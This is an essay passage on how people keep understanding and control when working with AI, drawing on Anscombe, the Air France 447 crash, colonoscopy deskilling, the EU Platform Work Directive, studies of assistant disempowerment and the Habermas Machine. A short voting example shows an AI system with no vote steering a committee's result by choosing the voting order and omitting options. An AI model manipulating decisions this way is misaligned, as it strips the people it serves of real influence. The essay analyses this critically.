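A nurse may not know that the trolley her robot parked outside bed six is blocking a patient's way. If the patient asks her why it is there, she can only say that the robot left it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built her 1957 book *Intention* around this kind of "why" question. When a person acts intentionally, it makes sense to ask her why, and she can answer without having to observe herself to find out what she is doing. Anscombe called this knowledge of one's own actions "practical knowledge".

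Thompson's encyclopedia entry *Intention* (1998) retells Anscombe's example of a shopper and a detective who follows him. Each has a list of what is in the basket. If the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. A nurse who learns from the record that the ward is sending a patient home has the same kind of knowledge as the detective, even though she helped bring about the discharge.

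### Saying what one is doing, and why

Zhang and Varshney argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* that AI tools can weaken practical knowledge. They imagine a man who is sketching a robot and has an AI tool draw the arm. If someone asks about the arm's shading, he can only say that the AI rendered it that way. If he had used watercolour, he could have explained even an unpredictable bleed by describing his technique.

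Selbst and Barocas distinguish two obstacles to understanding a system. A system is inscrutable if it is too complex for people to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow it but don't recognise its steps as reasons. Suppose a hospital gave a nurse every measurement and weight behind a ranking that put the patient in bed nine above the patient in bed two. The ranking would no longer be inscrutable, but she might still have nothing to tell the patient in bed two except that his weighted sum was lower.

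Nobody in a large group can explain everything it does. Zhang and Varshney draw on the philosopher Ben Laurence, who allows members to defer to someone who knows. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's route, but he knows that the crew is heading for harbour and that the captain could explain the rest. On this account, at least one suitably placed member must know what the group is trying to do, and each member's actions must make sense given that aim. The Thursday discharge fails this condition because no one knew why the patient was going home that day, so the doctor and the nurse had nobody to defer to.

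Zhang and Varshney go further, arguing that people can never really defer to an AI system because it isn't conscious and can't take part in giving and receiving reasons. The ward example doesn't seem to require so strong a claim. A nurse who relies on the triage score may be deferring, through the software, to a specialist who tested it and can say what it measures. The problem arises when no such specialist exists or she can't reach them. Philosophers also dispute how much Anscombe's standard demands. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on Anscombe's book, argues that intentional action doesn't strictly require knowledge of what one is doing.

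A participant in a collective who asks "why?" may need to know the state of the world, the collective's plan, and her own role in that plan. The ward's nurse knew that the patient could walk, but not that the ward was about to discharge him or that her "yes" would count as one of four approvals.

### How a cockpit remembers

A participant doesn't have to carry all this in her head. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins treats an airliner's pilots and cockpit instruments as a single system that thinks and remembers. He had observed crews on more than 100 flights.

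His example is a landing in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. As an airliner slows, its crew must extend panels on the wings, called flaps and slats, to keep enough lift. The lowest safe speed depends on the plane's weight and on how far the panels are out. About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the weight from a gauge and finds the card for that weight in a booklet. For 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128. The pilot props the card where both pilots can see it, and they slide small markers around the rims of their airspeed dials to those speeds. Then they can watch the needle approach each marker and extend the next panel in time.

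Neither pilot has to calculate or memorise the speeds, because the booklet lists them for each weight and the markers show the ones for this landing. The pilots may remember some of the numbers too, but the cockpit's memory doesn't depend on that.

The ward's record also combines knowledge that no single member has, but the pilots can inspect theirs. The card shows the weight next to the speeds, so either pilot can compare that weight with the gauge. Before landing, each checks the markers against the card and against the other pilot's dial. They also set everything up while they have time to think. The ward's staff saw only their own entries until the discharge letter showed them the result.

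Hutchins did not compare cockpits with and without these tools, so his study explains how the arrangement works but doesn't measure how many errors it prevents. In a later report for NASA, *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, he observed that all modern flight decks are easy to use when everything goes right, but that automated ones create new kinds of problems when something goes wrong.

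### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air safety investigation agency, reconstructed the flight's last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Shortly after two in the morning, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. One copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds". The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed readings, but neither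 copilot called for it.

The plane climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept raising the nose, when only lowering it could have saved them. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the plane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

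The crew lost track of all three things that a participant may need to know.

| What they needed to know | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The state of the world | The pilot flying may have thought the plane was going too fast. He said, "I have the impression we have speed". |
| The plan | He may not have realised that the controls had changed mode and that the plane could now stall. |
| Their own roles | The second copilot took control, and the first took it back at once without saying so. Later, both moved their sticks at the same time. |

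The instruments made this worse. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the long stall warning. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and reappeared, at one point directing them to raise the nose. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers discarded their readings of the wings' angle to the air, which silenced the stall warning while the plane was still deep in a stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by that warning would have concluded that he should keep the nose up, when he needed to lower it to recover from the stall.

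The cockpit's computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no message made this clear to the pilots. The computers also measured the angle that defines a stall, but no dial displayed it. This crew couldn't use the knowledge distributed across their cockpit because they couldn't see it, whereas the MD-80 crews could see theirs on a card.

The investigators used recordings to infer what the pilots were thinking, and they often qualify these inferences with "may". But they did not treat the crew as exceptional. Other pilots who had lost their airspeed readings on earlier flights had also often doubted the stall warning.

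### Skills that fade

The copilots had never trained at high altitude to fly by hand or to handle unreliable airspeed, according to the report, so the report doesn't show that automation had worn away those skills. To show that a skill has faded, researchers have to compare the same people's unaided work before and after automation arrives.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, made such a comparison at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the system was on some days and off on others. The researchers looked at roughly three months before and three months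 after the system was introduced, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after its introduction, when the doctors were getting used to it.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

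The last row shows that the doctors did no better with the AI than they had before it arrived. Comparing only the two rows after its arrival would show a gain of about 3 points, because the doctors' performance without it had fallen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefits of AI for this reason if doctors in the comparison group have already begun to rely on it.

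The fall has other possible explanations. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which would happen if those initial rates were partly due to luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient, which are the more worrying kind, did not change.

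Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the AI. If so, "deskilling" is slightly misleading, because the doctors lost vigilance, which might return faster than lost ability would.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as inspecting the bowel's blind spots. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. But the study did not measure where the doctors' attention went, so it can't show that they used it better elsewhere. In another letter,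 Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues. Doctors using AI moved their eyes less over the image and more often mistook normal tissue for a growth, which looks more like waiting for the machine than searching elsewhere.

Budzyń and colleagues replied to the letters by calling their work "hypothesis-generating" and saying the field still had to establish whether the effect was real. Other data may suggest the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites results from Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from working with such systems.

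The learning experiments described earlier, in which AI help harmed people's later unaided work, provide better evidence of cause. But those participants were learning new skills, not maintaining old ones. Skill loss is therefore an unproven risk for an experienced nurse on the ward, and the hospital should measure it.

### Meaningful human control

A hospital can ask whether its staff understand enough to be in control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an automated system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

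An observer can check tracking on the ward by varying the reasons and seeing whether the outcome changes. If the patient's infection had come back on Wednesday night, the doctor would have withheld her entry and the patient would have stayed, so the ward responds to that reason. But if the doctor had thought the patient should wait until Friday because his daughter was at work on Thursday, the record would have had no place for that reason and the letter would have printed anyway. The ward also responds to the managers' wish for two free beds. It therefore tracks some people's reasons but not others', and somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant.

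The tracing condition fails more clearly. The doctor understood the infection, the managers understood the rule, and the supplier understood the software. None of them understood how the three would combine for this patient, and none had agreed to answer for the result. The hospital could appoint a nurse to review all four entries before a discharge. She would need to know what the triage score leaves out and have time to look into anything that seemed odd. If the hospital only printed her name on the letter, she could be blamed for a decision that neither she nor anyone else understood.

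The crash of Air France 447 shows why responsibility without understanding isn't enough. The crew were in charge throughout, and investigators found that the plane's control surfaces always moved as the pilots' inputs directed. Everything the pilots did was meant to keep the plane in the air, but the result was the opposite. Van de Sande and colleagues write that teams must be able to recognise when automation is misleading them and act decisively.

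### Explanations

One remedy is to have AI systems explain their outputs. Scott and colleagues found that nurses rate outputs more highly when they can interpret them, but the ratings would also rise if explanations only increased nurses' trust and not their understanding.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people solved problems with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations did not improve the combined results, but they made people more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

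An overall score can hide this. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the nurse and the triage system disagreed about 25, and the system was right about 15 of those. Suppose that without explanations she accepts its answer in 10 of the 15 cases where it is right and 4 of the 10 where it is wrong, so that together they get 86 patients right. With fluent explanations, she accepts 13 of the 15 and 8 of the 10, and they get 85 right. The total barely changes, but she has almost stopped telling good advice from bad. A hospital should therefore test an explanation screen on cases where the system is wrong before adopting it.

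Zhang and Varshney suggest that systems should state their limits and uncertainty, and that people should learn every step of a task before automating it, so they know where the AI could make mistakes. They add that these proposals still need testing.

### Shared records, practice and handover

A record helps people understand only if they can take it in while they can still act on it. The speed card works because it puts a few numbers next to the weight they depend on. A similar card on the ward could list the four discharge entries, who made each, and what will happen when the last one arrives. A log of every message between the machines would be more useful to an inquiry than to a nurse in mid-shift. On Air France 447, one copilot read the computer's messages aloud in a disorganised way, and the investigators think this may have distracted his colleague from flying.

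Many people recommend regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule it and to audit performance with and without AI separately. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that time without AI is enough. The doctors there did 47% of the colonoscopies in the later period without it, and their unaided detection rate was still lower. Practice may need to include feedback on what people missed, which ordinary work seldom provides.

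Practice should also resemble the emergency. The pilot flying Air France 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed four months earlier, but he had not practised it at high altitude, where pilots have much less room for error. BEA recommended regular training in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. For the ward, that might mean a drill in which the triage system goes down on a busy night with its usual staff.

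There were three handovers on that flight. The first was a briefing the captain attended before he left. The investigators found no fault in it that would have changed what followed, although he never clearly said which copilot would stand in for him. The second came when the autopilot disconnected in an instant, with an alarm. The third came when the captain returned, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had "tried everything". He needed an account, in order, of the past 90 seconds, and nobody had time to give him one.

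If the triage system failed at three in the morning, a useful handover would give the night nurse the last reliable ranking, any uncertain scores, any unfinished tasks, and the name of the person now in charge. The case for this comes from a plane accident rather than a trial, and even a perfect handover can come too late. The investigators thought it was probably no longer possible to save the plane by the time the captain returned.

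### Slower and simpler

Slowing the work down can also protect understanding. Airliners must fly no faster than 250 knots below 10,000 feet, and Hutchins explains that the rule exists mainly to give pilots more time to see and avoid other aircraft. The hospital could likewise hold each discharge letter for fifteen minutes after the last entry, or send a nurse no more recommendations in an hour than she can check. Either limit would keep some beds occupied longer and make other patients wait. The hospital could try each limit on a few wards and count the delays and the mistakes that staff caught.

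Limits on complexity are harder to specify. The hospital might allow only one alarm at a time, with the most urgent first, or forbid changes to the triage software until someone has explained them to at least one person on the ward. But a system with few rules can still confuse people. The rule that silenced the stall warning below 60 knots was simple, but the pilots' manuals did not describe how the warning worked.

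## Keeping participants' choice

A nurse may know why the triage system put bed nine above bed two and still be unable to change the order. Suppose the hospital gives her a button that changes it, but pays a monthly bonus of €200 only to nurses who press the button fewer than five times. Her fifth override of the month will cost her €200, even if she is sure the ranking is wrong. The rules allow her to press the button, so she has a formal choice. For the choice to be real, she also has to know about the button, have time to use it and be able to afford losing the bonus.

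Counting options can hide the difference. Heitzig and Potham's measure would reflect the bonus rule only if its list of goals included, for example, seeing bed two first and still getting the bonus. Adding more buttons wouldn't help, and long menus also cause mistakes.

### Work managed by software

Many people already face this problem under "algorithmic management", where software does much of a manager's job. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Human Rights Watch, 2026, *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*). On delivery and taxi platforms, software typically assigns each job and sets its pay. It also rates workers based on customers' reviews and their work records, and it may suspend their accounts. Many platforms class these workers as self-employed, so on paper they can turn down any job.

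Surveys suggest that many platform workers aren't free to refuse work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers in a dozen countries accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of that group, or roughly 15% of everyone surveyed, later cleared their names.

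Flexible hours benefit some people, such as a student who wants three hours' work on a Friday evening, but they are worth less to someone who needs every hour's pay. A survey of more than 1,000 delivery riders in Paris and Bordeaux, published in March 2026, found that they worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Workers elsewhere told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting, unpaid, for orders.

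Human Rights Watch campaigns for stricter rules, and these figures cover harms and leave out the value of flexibility. They show that many workers have less choice than their contracts imply, but not that they would have more choice in an ordinary job.

### Consent on joining

Consent works when a person can find out what she is agreeing to and can say no without serious loss. A courier who lets an app track her location may understand the terms, but if she needs work tonight, she can't sensibly refuse them. The preamble to the European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), a law on work organised through apps, says that platform workers often can't refuse or withdraw consent without harming their position, so platforms should not rely on consent as grounds for processing their personal data. When people have so little power to refuse, banning the worst terms protects them better than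 asking for their consent.

Consent can also go out of date. A nurse who agreed to work with the triage system when it ranked patients did not agree to let it rate her, so the hospital should ask her again before adding that function. Some people never get to consent. The patient in bed six may have been unconscious when an ambulance brought him to the ward, and his daughter, as a bystander, had nothing to sign. A patient who could not consent at the start depends more on being able to refuse or leave later.

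### Refusing a single instruction

Refusal lets a participant decline one task and stay in the collective. It works if she loses little more than the task was worth. Suppose a driver earns €500 a week and turns down a €12 ride because the passenger is shouting at people in the street. If the platform then sends her 2% less work for four weeks, she loses another €40, so refusing a €12 ride has cost her €52.

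A driver may feel unable to refuse a ride even when there is no penalty for refusing. If she can't see how the platform uses refusals, she has to guess, and she will probably take the ride if she fears for her account. Publishing the rule, without changing it, could give her more real choice if the penalty is smaller than she feared.

In other cases, people are actually penalized for refusing. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts after they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. To avoid this, a system needs a place to record why someone refused and a rule that certain reasons carry no penalty. On the ward, the record should distinguish a nurse who ignores an instruction because a patient has just fainted from one who has taken a long break.

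### Overriding the system

An override goes further than a refusal because it changes what the collective does. If the nurse moves bed two to the top of the list, the robot brings that patient's medicines first.

The directive describes well what an override needs. The people who oversee a platform's automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority to overrule them, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing so. The ward's bonus rule would be hard to defend by that standard. But the directive protects only the overseers a platform appoints, and doesn't give a courier who thinks her route is dangerous the right to override it herself.

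Paperwork can also make the option to override useless. If accepting the ranking takes one click and changing it takes a ten-minute form, three overrides take the nurse half an hour. Requiring some effort is reasonable, because overruling the triage system at random would make care worse. A one-line reason takes a few seconds to write and may make her think. But the bonus rule penalises good and bad overrides alike, so a month without overrides could mean either that the rankings were excellent or that nobody dared to change them. The hospital could drop the bonus and review a sample of both overrides and acceptances, so that accepting a bad ranking also carries some risk for the nurse.

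### Delegation that can be withdrawn

Suppose the doctor lets the triage system confirm routine discharges. There are about 30 a week, and each used to take her ten minutes, so she saves five hours. The hospital soon gives her a clinic to run in that time. A year later, she is still allowed to take the discharges back at any time, but she no longer has five free hours a week to do them. She would also need the system's notes on unfinished cases and enough recent practice to judge them well.

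She can protect herself by setting limits at the start. The permission could lapse every three months unless she renews it, and she could keep deciding three of the routine cases each week, which would take her half an hour. The hospital would also need to be able to free the rest of those five hours at short notice. Managers may find that spare capacity hard to defend because it looks like waste when no one is using it.

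### Leaving with one's records and reputation

Leaving is a real option only if a participant has somewhere better to go and can afford the move. Suppose a courier earns 100 a year on her current platform, could earn 90 on another, and would have to spend 5 to move. Counting one year's earnings, she gains by leaving once her current earnings fall below 90 − 5 = 85, so they can drop by 15 before she is better off elsewhere.

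Three years later, her ratings, job history and regular customers are tied to the platform. If she moved, she would start at the bottom of another platform's list, so leaving now costs 40. She would gain by leaving only once her earnings fall below 50. Of the 50 she can lose before then, 10 comes from the platform's better pay and 40 from the cost of leaving. She may not notice that she has become locked in, because her pay need not fall when it happens.

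| Her situation | Leaving pays once she earns less than | How far conditions can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving costs 5 | 85 | 15 |
| Leaving costs 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Leaving costs 40, spread over four years | 80 | 20 |
| Leaving costs 5, but other platforms pay only 60 | 55 | 45 |

The third row shows that patience helps, because she bears the cost of leaving only once but earns the better pay every year. But she needs savings to get through the first few months. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, more than half of the riders in the French survey had gone at least one whole day in the previous year without a decent meal because they lacked money. People that poor can't wait for a move to pay off, so they are the most locked in.

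Under the directive, workers can take the data their work has generated, including ratings and reviews, and have the platform send it directly to a competitor free of charge. If that cut the courier's cost of leaving from 40 to 15, she would gain by leaving once she earned less than 75. Couriers who never meant to leave could benefit too, because the platform would risk losing couriers if it worsened its terms.

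However, the same article does not require the new platform to count old ratings. It also protects customers' data rights, so a cleaner may be unable to take her clients' phone numbers with her. As the last row shows, being able to leave easily helps little if someone's alternatives are nearly as bad.

### The Platform Work Directive

The directive's best-known rule requires the law to presume that a worker is an employee when the facts show that a platform directs and controls her, unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of the directive's rules on algorithmic management also apply to self-employed workers.

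| Subject | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Platforms may not process data on workers' emotions or private conversations, collect data while they are off duty, or predict whether they will join a union. |
| Disclosure | Workers must learn by their first working day which automated systems affect them, which main factors count and how much, and what can lead to suspension. |
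| Human oversight | Platforms need enough trained staff to oversee the systems and must evaluate the effects at least every two years. Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. |
| Explanation | Workers can ask a contact person to explain any automated decision. For a suspension or refused payment, they must get written reasons by the day it takes effect. |
| Review | Workers can ask for a review of a decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If it has infringed their rights, it must correct the decision or pay compensation. |

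The rule on human decisions most directly addresses the problem in the Texas survey. But a clerk who approved 200 suspensions a day on the software's advice might satisfy the rule's wording. The separate requirement for enough competent staff should prevent this, though regulators and courts will have to decide how many staff are enough. The right to review is also slow for a courier who depends on each week's pay, since she could lose two weeks' income before the platform had to answer her. The article on explanation and review excludes workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation.

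Only four EU countries put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (444.hu, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

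A country can miss the deadline and still protect its workers. Spain introduced its own presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium did so in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Poland's draft would go beyond the directive's minimum by letting the labour inspectorate reclassify workers, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). Regulators can also act under other laws, as Dutch regulators did in August 2026 when they fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

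Workers in the other countries are still waiting for the rules to become law. Financiarul's *Termenul de preluare în lege a regulilor UE pentru curierii și șoferii* warns Romanian couriers that they do not automatically become employees when the deadline passes. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are delaying in the hope that the EU will weaken the rules. It is too early to tell whether the directive gives workers more real choice, even in the four countries that were on time.

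### Handing decisions to an assistant

Someone who asks a personal AI assistant for advice can usually ignore the advice without losing pay or getting a lower rating. If she loses choice, it is more likely because she stops making decisions herself.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The research was led from Anthropic, which makes Claude. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for risks to the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because they can seldom tell from a transcript what the user really valued or did next.

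The most common severe risk was to beliefs and appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. Users gave these exchanges fewer thumbs-up than average, but they gave more than average to exchanges that had left them with false beliefs, so ratings can miss harms that users don't notice.

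In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause, and people who leave ratings may not be typical users. The main study is limited to one company's product, does not follow users from one conversation to the next, and uses that company's models to judge the conversations. The rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

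*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assistants' behaviour more directly. It sent 25 models 3,000 messages from simulated users, 500 for each of six behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote and screened the messages, and OpenAI's o3 scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for each fault on a list.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
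| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something essential | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
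| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

When asked to make a major decision, a typical model hesitated but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on handling such decisions and xAI's averaged 17.8%, but models from the same company could differ just as much. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8%, while its GPT-4.1 scored only 3.5%. Newer models did not always do better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

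All of these models are now out of date, and each test was a single message from an invented person. The scores also depend on the researchers' view of what supports agency. When 468 people rated some of the answers, they often disagreed, and o3's ratings agreed with their average more closely than a typical individual's did. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

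### When people want someone else to decide

An assistant loses points on the benchmark for making a decision that the user asked it to make. But a tired adult who asks an assistant to choose between two job offers has already made a choice, and an assistant that hands the question back overrules her. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as a loss in itself, and they point out that adults sometimes choose to accept another's authority. They also don't think that people who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost power if they have GPS.

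One reply is that delegation remains a person's own choice only while it is informed and reversible. She needs to know which decisions the assistant will make, roughly how well it makes them, and whose interests it serves. She must also be able to take those decisions back without excessive difficulty or loss. But taking them back may not undo what the assistant has already done. The users who regretted their messages could stop asking for drafts, but they couldn't unsend what they had sent. An assistant could therefore book a table without asking, but should wait for the person's approval before resigning from her job for her.

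Some delegations should not be instantly reversible. For example, someone who is trying to stop gambling might ask an assistant to block payments to betting sites and to ignore any midnight request to lift the block. The block would be useless if she could lift it at once. A week's delay would let her change her mind without giving in to an impulse.

Staying informed also takes effort after a user starts delegating. A developer may change the model overnight, and a user who no longer makes a certain kind of decision may lose the knowledge to judge whether the assistant still makes it well. She could keep some of that knowledge by occasionally deciding before she looks at the assistant's recommendation.

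## Keeping participants' influence over the collective

Someone who hands decisions to her own assistant can take them back without asking anyone, but a member of a collective shares control with the other members. Giving each member one vote doesn't guarantee equal control. Suppose a committee of five sets the ward's discharge rules, and a rule needs three votes to pass. The members are a nurse, a doctor, a patients' representative and two copies of one AI system. The copies always vote alike, so in practice they are a single delegate with two votes.

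The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how much influence a voting rule gives each member. Each member's count is the number of ways the others could vote that would let that member's vote decide the result. The member's index is this count divided by the sum of everyone's counts.

The three people can vote in eight ways, and the delegate decides the outcome in six of them. In the other two, either all three vote yes and the rule passes without the delegate, or none do and the delegate's two votes aren't enough. The nurse decides the outcome only when the other yes votes add up to exactly two, which happens when, of the others, only the delegate votes yes or only the doctor and the patients' representative do.

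| Member | Share of votes | Cases decided | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegate | 40% | 6 of 8 | 50% |
| Each person | 20% | 2 of 8 | 16.7% |

The committee could correct this by requiring four votes to pass a rule. The delegate would then decide the outcome in four cases and each person in two, so the delegate's index would fall to 40%, equal to its share of the votes. The index would look fair, but only the delegate would have a veto, because the three people could not pass a rule without it, while it could pass one with any two of them.

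The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If the doctor is too busy to read the proposals and always votes as the delegate does, the two of them have three votes, so the delegate decides everything, but the delegate's index would still be a half.

### Choosing the options and their order

An AI system with no vote has an index of zero, but it can still determine the result if it arranges the voting. Suppose the ward can afford a night nurse, a second robot or a better day room, and only the three people vote.

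| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Night nurse | Robot | Day room |
| Doctor | Robot | Day room | Night nurse |
| Patients' representative | Day room | Night nurse | Robot |

Two of the three prefer the night nurse to the robot, two prefer the robot to the day room, and two prefer the day room to the night nurse. If the AI system puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins. To get the robot, for example, it starts with a vote between the day room and the night nurse. The day room wins that vote and then loses to the robot.

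The system gains a further advantage by drafting the options. If it leaves out a fourth option that all three people would have preferred, changing the order of voting cannot restore it. The committee could let any member add an option and could set the voting order by lot, but neither rule would help members who have no time to think of alternatives.

### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator has this drafting power by design. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of such a mediator, the "Habermas Machine", with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

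Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to one another. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and a language model turned the opinions into many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the statements, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which ones to show. The participants ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winning statement. The system revised it, and they voted again.

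In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine with a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who could earn a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This modest lead over amateurs gives little indication of how the machine would compare with a professional mediator.

In a separate test with 245 people, groups preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions by a version of the machine that wasn't given them, so what participants wrote did change the result. The researchers also estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's views. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views received a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms.

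Members of a group also came to agree more. They moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, and the majority's lead grew by about eight percentage points. It did not change among people who only read one another's opinions. The machine may not be the only cause, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement when a group preferred the human mediator's statement. A further trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population gave similar results.

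The participants could shape each statement but had no say over what the groups discussed. A language model suggested the questions, and the researchers vetted them. Participants also could not change the voting rule or see the statements that the machine had discarded based on its own predictions.

### Later studies and criticism

Several of the same researchers examine these hidden stages in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They compare the predicted rankings to voting. If the model misreads people who write in non-standard English, for example, it in effect spoils their ballots. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. They also point out that the original system had no special mechanism to ensure that its candidate statements covered a range of views.

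These problems are harder to spot in larger groups, since nobody can easily check a summary of a thousand opinions. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the statements in two more stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but the result could depend heavily on who sits where. Suppose the tables were grouped into ten clusters of ten, and each stage followed its majority. A view held by six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters would then prevail with only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 supporters out of 1,000. A mediator that looks for common ground should do better than majority rule, but whoever assigns the seats would still have some power over the result.

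Evidence from large groups is less encouraging than the 2024 results. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that when language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, every model represented self-described minority opinions less well than the rest. This doesn't contradict the 2024 results, because the two studies measured representation differently and the later one tested summaries without rounds of criticism. Criticism may be what protects a minority, but it also takes up most of the time people spend on the process.

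*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which discussion need not aim at consensus. A committee member, for example, might reasonably want the record to show that she disagreed and why. Tessler and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. Palomo Hernández objects that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Participants who only write opinions and criticisms can't change that view.

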